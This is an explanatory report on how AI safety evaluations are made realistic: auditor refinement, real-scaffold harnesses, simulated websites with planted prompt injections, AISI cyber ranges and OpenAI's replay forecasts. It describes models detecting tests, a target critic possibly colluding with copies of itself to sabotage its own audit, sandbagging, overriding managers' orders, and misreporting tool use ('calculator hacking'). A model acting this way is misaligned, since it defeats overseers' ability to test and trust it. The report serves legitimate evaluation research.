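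Overall, Petri's judge gave the refined audits higher scores for concerning behaviour with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lower scores with GPT-5.5. Many of GPT-5.5's high scores in ordinary audits came from drastic actions under pressure. For example, it alerted the regulator against its managers' orders when it was acting as a power station's monitoring system. In the refined version, no one gave it such an order and the plant manager was reachable, so it raised the matter internally. These results don't show whether the other three models had been behaving better because they suspected a test, since the refined audits also changed the situations they faced.

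### Running the target in its real scaffold

With critique refinement, the auditor still has to write the system prompt and define the tools. DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness) instead runs the target inside a real coding scaffold, such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI, and intercepts the messages between the scaffold and the target. The scaffold supplies its usual system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders, while the auditor plays the user and writes the tool results. According to Meridian Labs' *Dish*, testers can also load a real code repository into the sandbox, so that the target gets the actual contents when it reads a file.

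Ahlqvist and colleagues tested DISH on 12 coding scenarios and a reworded version of each. With DISH, the win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. For Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash it rose by only one or two points, which could be chance. DISH alone didn't reduce the suspicion that targets voiced, but adding critique refinement did. The combination had the highest win rate for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

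Most of these scenarios involved high stakes, such as a chance for the target to copy itself to an outside server, so the task itself may have revealed that many of them were tests. To remove that clue, the researchers took the first message of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and asked a judge to compare each simulation with the original. Even with ordinary work, the better of the two methods had a win rate below 20% against the real sessions for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and combining the methods didn't reliably help. For Opus 4.7, DISH lowered the average win rate from 15.8% to 13.6%, but the judge preferred DISH to ordinary Petri in 59.2% of direct comparisons, so researchers can't always rank two methods by comparing each with real sessions.

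Invented tool results are a likely reason for the remaining gap. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines a security incident at AISI, used Petri to simulate internet services such as GitHub. Most of the models it tested raised the possibility, in a majority of runs, that these services were simulated.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), the auditor takes over a real coding session partway through and steers it towards a planned situation for at most three exchanges. The judge picked these audits as real in 42% of comparisons, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits that the same auditor built from scratch. But the judge read the real part of each session along with the invented ending, so the 42% partly reflects material that was not simulated. Even so, starting from a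 real session gives the target fewer invented details to notice.

### Spending the same money on more attempts

Testers can give the auditor more chances to find a failure instead of making each audit more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared the two approaches. They let the auditor roll conversations back and raised its limit from 30 turns to 235, which cost about as much as critique refinement. A typical audit then had eight branches with Sonnet 4.6, nine with Opus 4.8 and five with GPT-5.5.

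The extra branches drew out more concerning behaviour but looked less realistic. With Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch of each audit averaged a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement and 9% for an ordinary audit. The researchers chose that branch using half of the real transcripts and measured its win rate on the other half. Using the same transcripts for both raised the figure to 26%, because some branches had won by luck. With Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, choosing the most realistic branch gave no clear improvement over an ordinary audit.

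Later branches also tended to abandon the seed. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, the most concerning branch that still followed the seed scored 0.36 on average, on the judge's scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary audit scored 0.23 and a refined one 0.35, so critique refinement did about as well as branching. With Opus 4.8, the most concerning branch scored 0.28 and an ordinary audit 0.13. Some of the increase comes from picking the highest of nine scores, which will usually be higher than a single score.

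More branches are the better use of the budget when testers want to know whether a model can be led into misbehaviour at all, since one clear case answers the question. Critique refinement is better when they plan to rely on a model's good behaviour, since good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence. Ahlqvist and colleagues favour branches for finding misbehaviour in current models, which they think rarely game evaluations, but they expect realism to matter more if models start doing so.

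A tester with a small budget can use both methods in turn. On the simulated shared drive, ordinary audits with many branches might show which ten situations tempt the agent most. Repeating those ten with critique refinement would cost about $200 at Sonnet 4.6 prices. Refining only the turns that matter most might also save money, but the researchers haven't tested this.

### Whether to trust the target as critic

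In critique refinement, copies of the target write the critiques and choose the winning drafts for the target's own audit. Using the target makes sense because the aim is to remove the clues that this particular model would notice. But a model that wanted to pass its safety tests could undermine them by giving useless advice, or by consistently choosing drafts with some small oddity that other copies of it would recognise. The audited copy would then know it was being tested and behave well without saying why. If the same model also judged the win rate, it could call the audits realistic, and the tester would believe that the test was convincing and the model was safe.

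Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of such collusion in the models' reasoning, and they expect that testers could detect it in current and near-future models. They also had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 judge each other's coding audits, and critique refinement still improved the win rates. This makes it less likely that the gains reflect one model's particular preferences. It doesn't rule out sabotage by the critic, because another model might not notice a hidden signal between copies of the same model.

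A critic can also make an audit follow its seed less closely. With GPT-5.5 as the target, the score for following the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The researchers then replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, on the ten seeds most prone to the problem, and the score recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. GPT-5.5's critiques had mentioned the seed's specific purpose only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8's, so GPT-5.5's advice more often steered the auditor away from the test. However, Opus 4.8 more often refused to give advice in high-stakes scenarios.

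Using a different model as the critic would remove the target's most direct way to influence its own audit, but the critic may notice different clues than the target does. When Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than Gemini 3 Pro to mistake the harmful ones for tests. So a Gemini critic might approve a message that would make a Claude target suspicious.

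## Building working copies of websites and networks

Even with a critic checking every draft, Petri's auditor still has to invent each tool result and remember it later. With working software, it doesn't have to do either. A file server records each deletion in a database and reads the same database for every listing, so the old budget can't reappear after it is deleted. The server also writes every log entry its code specifies and applies only the rules in that code, whereas the language models that Liu and colleagues tested left out entries and made up rules.

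Working copies take a lot of work to build because developers have to write the code for every action before the test begins. If the agent tries to restore an earlier version of a file and they haven't built that feature, the button does nothing, and the agent may get stuck or conclude that the site is a mock-up. Developers also have to fill the software with believable records, write a script that resets it, and debug all of it.

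Some systems try to get the benefits of both. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes one in which a language model simulates the tools while another, the state manager, keeps a structured record of the simulated world. A fact can enter the record only if the starting scenario contained it or a tool with permission to change the simulated world created it, and the model simulating the tools must answer from the record. Without this rule, one invented transaction can affect the rest of the conversation, because later replies build on earlier ones. The system scored 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool results across 49,331 conversations. But only a prompt enforces the rule, and the state manager is a language model, so it can lose track of complicated changes.

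*MCP-Persona* (2026) tests agents on personal apps. Before the test, a model studies recorded calls to a real tool, including failed ones, and writes a Python program that imitates the tool and saves its records between calls. The program may still imitate the tool incorrectly, but it will make the same mistake in every run, so a tester can find it and fix it once.

### Google's copy of the web

Google has used code-writing agents to build working websites on a much larger scale. Its *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, published in November 2026, describes a closed environment with thousands of simulated sites. Google uses the environment to test auto browse, a Chrome feature in which an AI agent visits websites and fills in forms for the user. Testing on the real web would have been risky, and also unreliable because sites keep changing.

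A tester might ask the agent to download the latest episode of a podcast from the user's YouTube account. The request contains no web address, so the agent has to work out where to go.

1. The agent opens YouTube's real address in a Chrome browser that runs inside a sandbox.
2. The sandbox captures the connection before it reaches the internet and passes it to a local proxy, a program that answers in place of the real website.
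3. The proxy creates a certificate for that address. Browsers use certificates to check that they have reached the right site.
4. The proxy sends back a generated site, and Chrome displays it under the real address without a warning.

The certificate is necessary because Chrome blocks this kind of interception, which attackers can use to impersonate websites. Chrome accepts only certificates that trace back to an authority it trusts, so the engineers added their own authority to the test browser. An attacker would need administrator control of a user's computer to do the same, but Google controls everything in the sandbox. Serving the pages without encryption would have been simpler, but Chrome would have marked them "Not Secure".

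This works well for an agent that only looks at web pages. Google's engineers think the same design could extend to coding agents, according to Mediasat. But those agents can run commands, so they could inspect the certificate and find an issuer that no public website uses.

To create a site, a person describes what a user would do there, such as buying something with a coupon. A research agent turns this description into a specification, which for a shop might include product filters, a cart that keeps its contents and a checkout with several pages. A builder agent writes the code. Critic agents then open the site in a browser, click, type and look at screenshots. They check that forms reject invalid entries, that the code produces no errors, that pages fit different screens and that the labels for screen readers work. The builder fixes the faults they report, and the critics check again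 because a fix can introduce new ones.

Google also found that its own test setup could make the agent suspect a test. When all the simulated sites shared one test domain, for example, the tester had to tell the agent to visit an obviously artificial address for the copy of YouTube, which made it suspicious. Intercepting connections to the real address avoids this.

The other problem was that engineers originally chose an attack with a parameter in the page's address, and models often noticed it and realised they were in a test. Engineers now put the attack's identifier in a request header instead, which is information that a browser sends to a site but doesn't show on the page. The server reads the header and inserts the attack.

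Google could fix both faults without changing the situation being tested. However, copies that use real addresses need to be more accurate. A model trained on a lot of text about YouTube may know what its pages look like and which channels exist, so a rough copy could look more suspicious under the real name than an invented video site would.

These attacks are indirect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in web content to make an agent do something its user never asked for. Because Google controls the server, it can plant the injections in text, images, screen-reader labels or the tools a page offers to agents, at any step of a task. Mediasat reports that a security engineer can write and test a few dozen attacks a day by hand. The automated pipeline generates more than 1,000 variants a day per engineer, over 30 times as many.

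That figure is the number of variants, not the number of weaknesses found. A thousand rewordings of one instruction on one shopping page are weaker evidence than a few dozen different attacks on different sites, just as repeats of one task are weaker evidence than new tasks. Running a thousand variants a day would also cost $1,840 in computing at $1.84 a run, the average on the public leaderboard, so the engineer's time may no longer be the main expense.

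### From puzzles to whole networks

An imitation website is good enough for testing how an agent reacts to what is on a page, but testing whether a model can break into a company's network requires real software, because the model has to deal with that software's actual protections and flaws.

The UK's AISI first tested this ability with capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which a model connects to a vulnerable computer and tries to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. A program can mark the answer by comparing it with the flag, and public puzzles come with data on how quickly people solved them.

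*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives the institute's reasons for moving on from puzzles. People post solutions to public puzzles online, so a model may already know them. Many puzzles run only on Linux, although corporate networks also use Windows. A typical puzzle has few false trails and at most a handful of machines, which can all reach one another, so it doesn't require the long and often boring exploration that a real network would. The score usually shows whether the model found the hidden text, but not whether it could have caused any real effect. Puzzles also rarely include good security monitoring, though a model's ability to avoid detection is the first thing Ghanem would want to check.

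A cyber range is a simulated network that resembles the systems testers are worried about. Ghanem's requirements include computers with different operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network and realistic defensive tools. The contents also have to be consistent with each other, so that a document in one department might describe the systems of another. The grader checks whether the model achieved the intended effect, which for a factory might mean changing the behaviour of a simulated machine controller.

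AISI runs its ranges on its own physical servers, which host many virtual machines, each a complete simulated computer. It considered extending the simpler technology it used for puzzles, but that would have made it hard to include Windows machines or realistic monitoring.

Ghanem suggests that good cyber ranges are scarce because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Many companies don't have a good test copy of their own systems, since their engineers would rather spend the time securing the real ones. Ranges for training people are more common, but they often demonstrate a single weakness and leave the player few choices. Programs that assemble ranges automatically from a stock of parts have trouble producing a coherent story.

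One of AISI's first ranges was The Last Ones, a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Because the designers knew the steps, they could measure partial progress. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

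UK AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. AISI had already warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) covers its hardest range to date, the network that took five months to build. The US security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, helped review its security design.

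Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, it has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators and security software on individual machines. The designers hardened the network and did not deliberately leave a way in. They told the models to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems and gave them no other guidance.

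Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50.

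A model's failure is harder to interpret when the designers haven't planted a route through the network. The designers of The Last Ones knew that it had a solution, but nobody knew of a route through Zero Energy. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol there, its failures might have meant that the model was too weak or that the network was secure. The later models' successes showed that there was a way in.

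The range differed from a real company's network in several ways, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction. The most important difference is probably that no person or AI responded to signs of an attack, although protective software ran automatically. A real security team would have had about 15 hours to notice and stop GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

Other tests suggest that defenders could change the outcome. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent took over two simulated networks that nobody was defending. In trials with AI defenders, two of the defensive setups kept the attacker from taking any target, and one of these cost a fraction of the other. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured the ability to evade detection separately, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Active defenders would therefore test a skill in which GPT-6 Astra was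 barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack fully hardened targets, so a report that calls a network "hardened" needs to list its protections.

The setup error also made the task easier by giving the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. The result therefore shows only what the models can do once inside a network. Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI's ranges assumed initial access because attackers have many ways to get it, but the designers of Zero Energy meant the models to get past the outer machines first. The error doesn't explain the gap between the models if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access. In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test models from both outside and inside.

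AISI also had to switch off a Windows security feature because it worked poorly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines, the setup that let the institute include Windows. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both weaknesses may have helped the models.

Other differences probably made the task harder. The network had no real users to make mistakes and none of the neglected old systems that companies accumulate. AISI also gave the models no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. The NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks the range may be more secure than many live corporate networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The range also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, but it isn't clear whether adding them would have helped or hindered the models.

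The testers had disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. This was right for measuring ability, but the result is weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released versions. Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks unaided, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees.

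### How the two compare

Google needs many varied websites that don't make the agent suspicious, while AISI needs a few networks that are difficult for the right reasons.

| | Mirror Dimension | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Agents write each site from a person's brief | Five months of specialist work |
| Upkeep | Regenerate sites when the real ones change | Install updates, fix errors and design harder networks as models improve |
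| Reset | A fresh sandbox with the same sites for each run | Restore every virtual machine in the network |
| Realism | Real addresses, but imitation sites | Genuine software, but an invented company with no staff |

A simulated shop needs less upkeep than a simulated network such as Zero Energy. The shop stays useful as long as it resembles a real one, even if every agent can buy things there. Zero Energy lost much of its value once models could solve it every time, though it can still serve as a baseline for weaker models or for networks with defenders added.

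Reset speed matters more for websites than for networks because testers run many short tasks on websites. *Weblica* (2026), a collection of generated sites for training web agents, sets up or resets an environment in about 50 to 150 milliseconds. Restoring the 20 or so virtual machines in a cyber range takes little time compared with a 15-hour run, but each parallel run needs its own copy of the whole network.

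Recognising the test also has different consequences. If an agent realises a shop is fake, it may ignore a planted instruction that it would have followed on a real site. In Zero Energy, the testers told the models to take control of the network, and a model can't succeed just because it knows the company is invented. It might still fail on purpose, which would be a concern for GPT-5.6 Sol's result but not for the other two models'.

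### Generating websites for a few dollars

*InfiniteWeb* (2026), a system that automatically builds websites for training agents, uses about 360,000 input tokens and 340,000 output tokens per site, which costs $1.93 at OpenAI's batch prices for GPT-5. The median site takes about 20 minutes to build, and the system can build many at once.

Copying an existing site costs about the same. In *WebAnything* (2026), the recorded cost averaged $2.63 per site across 84 sites, with a median of $1.60. But only 59 of the 85 sites in the set passed the checks. Fifteen failed because the original site blocked the copying, six failed for other reasons, and five had no report. Dividing the total recorded cost by the number of successful copies gives about $3.75 each. This is an underestimate, because the records omit the cost of running browsers and some of the model calls.

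Vendors charge about $20,000 for a copied website, while a tester can generate one for $3.75. Part of the difference is human work, because vendors pay people to check their products, while the WebAnything set has no recorded manual debugging or repair of individual sites after the initial setup. A tester who generates a site still has to check whether it works.

Generating the site is also a small part of the cost of using it. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a set of tests on self-hosted websites, cost between $166 and $800 in model use for 300 tasks, or $0.55 to $2.67 per task. In runs with coding agents, judging the results added less than $4 for the whole set. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) found that writing the websites was a small and stable part of the cost of generating training data. The largest expense was writing out step-by-step reasoning for agents to learn from, which a tester doesn't need.

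The main weakness of cheap copies is that they reproduce a site's appearance better than its behavior. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a coding agent rebuilds a site from screenshots, adds scripts that start and reset it, and repeatedly debugs the result. The copies preserve the sites' functional structure but aren't identical to the originals. A screenshot of a shared drive shows a delete button, but not whether deleting a folder also removes it for everyone else, so the coding agent has to guess at what may be the most important detail for a safety test.

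Generated sites also tend to resemble one another. Weblica used Claude Code to write 2,560 training sites with 44,227 tasks, and found that the sites converged on a narrow range of styles and content unless the category and look of each one were deliberately varied. Without this variation, a tester may have hundreds of sites that amount to only a few different situations. Models could also learn to associate the shared look with tests.

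*WebForge* (2026) tries to combine realism, reproducibility and scale. Its agents search real websites for product information, images and news text to put on the generated pages. The pages must not hint at the task. Each site stores its state in the browser, so shopping carts and forms work without a server. A site can also compute a code from the tested agent's actions, so the grader can easily check the outcome. But records in one site's browser storage don't automatically appear elsewhere, so an agent that orders a lamp and then checks its email will find no confirmation unless the builder has connected the two.

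*MyPCBench* (2026) generates a whole simulated computer from one specification of a fictional person. Claude Code built 17 working imitations of consumer products, including a bank, an airline and a taxi service. A fixed program then uses the specification to fill in all their databases, along with the person's browsing history and files, so a trip can appear both in the airline's records and as a boarding pass in the person's documents. The system saves a snapshot of the finished computer, and the researchers can rebuild everything from the specification alone.

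The same approach might answer Ghanem's objection to automatically assembled cyber ranges, since every machine's contents could come from one story. But it wouldn't supply the real software. A generated imitation of a mail server has whatever flaws the coding agent introduced, so breaking into it shows little about the real product.

An imitation of the architecture firm's shared drive is enough. A tester could write one specification of the firm's staff, projects and contracts, and generate the drive, email and calendar from it. The tester's time is then best spent manually testing the few functions that decide the result, which means deleting a file, restoring it, checking the log and repeating this after a reset. If the restore button doesn't work, an agent that deleted the signed contract by mistake and tried to restore it will look as careless as one that never noticed.

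## Replaying recorded use with a new model

Whoever generates a shared drive for a test also has to make up the request that starts it, but a company with an older model in use already has months of real requests. OpenAI's deployment simulation replays those requests to an unreleased model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure and compares its forecasts with how the models behaved after release.

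### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest, starting with the current model's reply.
2. The candidate, which is the model awaiting release, writes its own reply in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
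3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The developer adds any new kind to its list, fixes a grading prompt for every kind on the list, and counts how often each one occurs. That frequency is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search, which OpenAI called calculator hacking. It might do this when a user asks for the combined population of four cities, for example. In a replay, the grader checks the candidate model's reasoning, tool calls and answer for this behavior. It grades only the last reply, because an older model wrote the earlier ones.

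The fifth step is unusual for a safety test. A score on a set of difficult prompts can't turn out to be wrong, but a forecast of 25 hateful replies per 100,000 can. (For GPT-5.4, the real figure was 39.)

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and 200,000 with each of its three predecessors. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of delusions, and the other nine mostly concerned the model's honesty, for example whether it invented a tool's output or claimed to have finished work it hadn't done.

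### The size of a miss

To compare a forecast with reality, the researchers used the symmetric multiplicative error. For two rates r₁ and r₂, this is

max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasts that are too high or too low by the same factor get the same score. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both score 1.5. The difference between the rates would be less useful, because an error of 10 per 100,000 hardly matters for a behaviour that occurs 300 times in 100,000 replies but matters a lot for one that occurs twice.

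The ratio doesn't work if a behaviour never appears in the sample, so the researchers add half an incident to every count and one to the number of replies. Zero incidents in 200,000 replies then gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2:

35.2 / 1.7 ≈ 21

For a model that wrote ten million replies a day, the developer would have expected 170 cases daily and got 3,520. GPT-5.2's real rate had been 11.0 per 100,000 replies, or 1,100 cases a day at that volume, so the forecast suggested that the habit was disappearing when it had tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

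### How good the forecasts were

Most forecasts were much closer than that. OpenAI gives a median error of 1.5 and says the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that correlation is easy to achieve because certain behaviours are always more common than others. For example, GPT-5.4 presented invented facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 replies and gave unsafe help with self-harm in about 4, so even a crude method would put those two in the right order.

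A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to know which behaviours will become more common. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, on nine kinds of harmful content over three releases. Challenging Prompts consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts 7 times (54%).

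Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. When the real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, neither method was much better than chance. The simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9.

The researchers had also registered a prediction that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming they would equal GPT-5.2's. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for seven of the categories, with errors calculated from the published rates.

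| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
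| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

For the formal test, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome. If a grader finds K cases in N replies and the forecast rate was p, the loss is

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower loss is better. This score gives the most weight to common behaviours and large misses, so a few categories dominated the result. The simulation did worst by comparison on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and best on lying about tools. Without those first two categories it would have won comfortably, but a developer can't leave out the worst misses, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

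Williams and colleagues report that the simulation was closer to the real rates than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the other 9. They attribute this to GPT-5.4 behaving much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, and to a fairly constant bias in the simulation that shows up most when little has changed. Singling out the categories with large changes somewhat favors the simulation, because those are by definition the ones where assuming no change does badly. A developer also learns which categories they are only after release. But assuming no change can never predict an increase, and the simulation did predict that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2.

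The simulation's rate forecasts were more accurate than those from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories. The researchers don't treat this as a confirmed prediction because they corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the results. Before the correction, the simulation's forecasts were more accurate in 8 of 9 categories. The researchers also improved the simulation and revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

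Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers know of in ChatGPT conversations during these releases. Their audit would have caught it before GPT-5.1 came out, but they established this afterwards, when they already knew what to look for. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new misbehaviour. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. If so, a new behaviour would have to be rarer than about 1 in 35,000 to have a reasonable chance of being missed.

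The assumption is generous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of a related monitor, which rates misbehaviour in coding sessions from 0 to 4. When the researchers removed the description of a known category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, it still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at least 2. But it rated fewer than half of them 3, and human reviewers mainly look at transcripts rated 3 or 4.

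### Whether the model can tell

Replayed conversations should be hard to recognise as tests because real people wrote the user messages. To check this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write all the replies, then asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether each full transcript came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests.

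The traditional tests included public programming and mathematics problems as well as scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. The copies' reasoning suggested that they mostly relied on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. A tester could remove some of those clues without replaying anything, so the comparison overstates the need for replay. The false alarms in real traffic mostly came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Because some ordinary use looks like a test, no simulation of it should score far below 5%.

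GPT-5.2's reasoning showed the same pattern. It mentioned that the model's alignment might be under evaluation in 0.007% of simulated conversations and 0.018% of real ones, compared with 26.8% of the scenarios about scheming.

Oddly, suspicion of being tested was rarer in the simulation than in real use. One reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that models tend to remark on being tested when a tool fails or something unexpected happens, such as a file changing since they last read it, and that the simulation may have contained fewer of these surprises.

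GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations in this experiment, but in an actual forecast the candidate model continues conversations containing another model's replies. It might detect that their style differs from its own.

### Where the errors come from

A replay can go wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real product, for example if a search tool returns different results. It can also go wrong because people ask the new model different things from what they asked the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by having GPT-5.4 replay two sets of conversations, one from GPT-5.2's users and one from its own users after release. They could then write the total error as a product:

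forecast / real rate = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / real rate)

In the first bracket, the model and the simulated setting are the same, so any difference comes from the users' messages. In the second, the model and the messages come from the same period of use, so any difference comes from the setting. The two errors can cancel out. For example, if a faulty search tool halves the rate of some behaviour and the older messages double it, the forecast will match the real rate despite both errors.

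The largest errors came from the setting. If the setting had been perfect, the worst error would have been about 2.5 rather than 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replays with software other than what serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking involves a browser tool, so it makes sense that a software mismatch would affect it more than a category like violent wrongdoing, which depends mainly on the text of the request.

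This was good news for OpenAI, since engineers can fix a simulated setting but can't get future users' messages in advance. It also gives testers a way to check a replay before relying on it. They can have the current model replay its own recent conversations, which requires no new model or forecast. Any gap between the result and the model's real rates must come from the setting or from chance.

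Changes in users' messages still matter. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week while one model was in use than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the standing instructions during that time. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

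### Rebuilding the tools from a recording

A chat reply depends mostly on the text that came before it. A coding agent's next step also depends on files and services that have changed since the original session, and rebuilding them exactly is often impractical.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a tool simulator, a language model that stands in for the tools, as in ToolEmu. ToolEmu's simulator had to invent everything, but OpenAI's had four aids:

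- The original session. If the candidate makes the same call that the older model made, the simulator can return the same result, and for a similar call it can adapt that result. It can also reproduce failures, such as a service that was briefly unavailable. This matters because unexpected failures often lead models to misbehave.
- The codebase as it stood at the time, including files that the user hadn't yet added to version control. The simulator can run a command on this copy and return the real output, as long as the command needs no network or other outside system.
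- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other conversations, which shows what a particular tool's replies normally look like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can find out what a request would probably have returned.

The copied codebase should prevent state drift in the files, because the simulator doesn't have to keep track of changes to them. The architecture firm could likewise use a snapshot of its shared drive from the day somebody asked an agent to tidy it.

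The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools. A judge read the shared beginning of each session and compared the real ending with a simulated one. The realism win rate was 11.6% with none of the aids and 49.5% with all four, close to the ideal of 50%. Each aid the researchers tested helped on its own, and the benefits added up.

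The 49.5% is less impressive than it looks. The researchers included only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code, and those are presumably the easiest to reconstruct. They also had agents alternately improve the simulator and strengthen the judge over eight rounds, so the figure measures performance against a judge that the simulator had been tuned against. Like any realism win rate, it also depends on who is judging.

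When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions with the simulated tools, OpenAI found that the misbehaviour rates were "just about" within the margin of error of the real ones. This is more useful to a tester than evidence that the simulation fools a judge, because a simulation can do that and still change how the model behaves.

The original session helps less the further the candidate departs from it. If the candidate lists a folder that the older agent also listed, the simulator can copy the recorded listing. If the candidate searches for a password that the older agent never looked for, the simulator has no recorded result and must rely on the other aids or make something up. The simulation is therefore likely to be weakest when the candidate does something the older agent never did, which is also when the developer most needs it to be accurate.

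### The method in later releases

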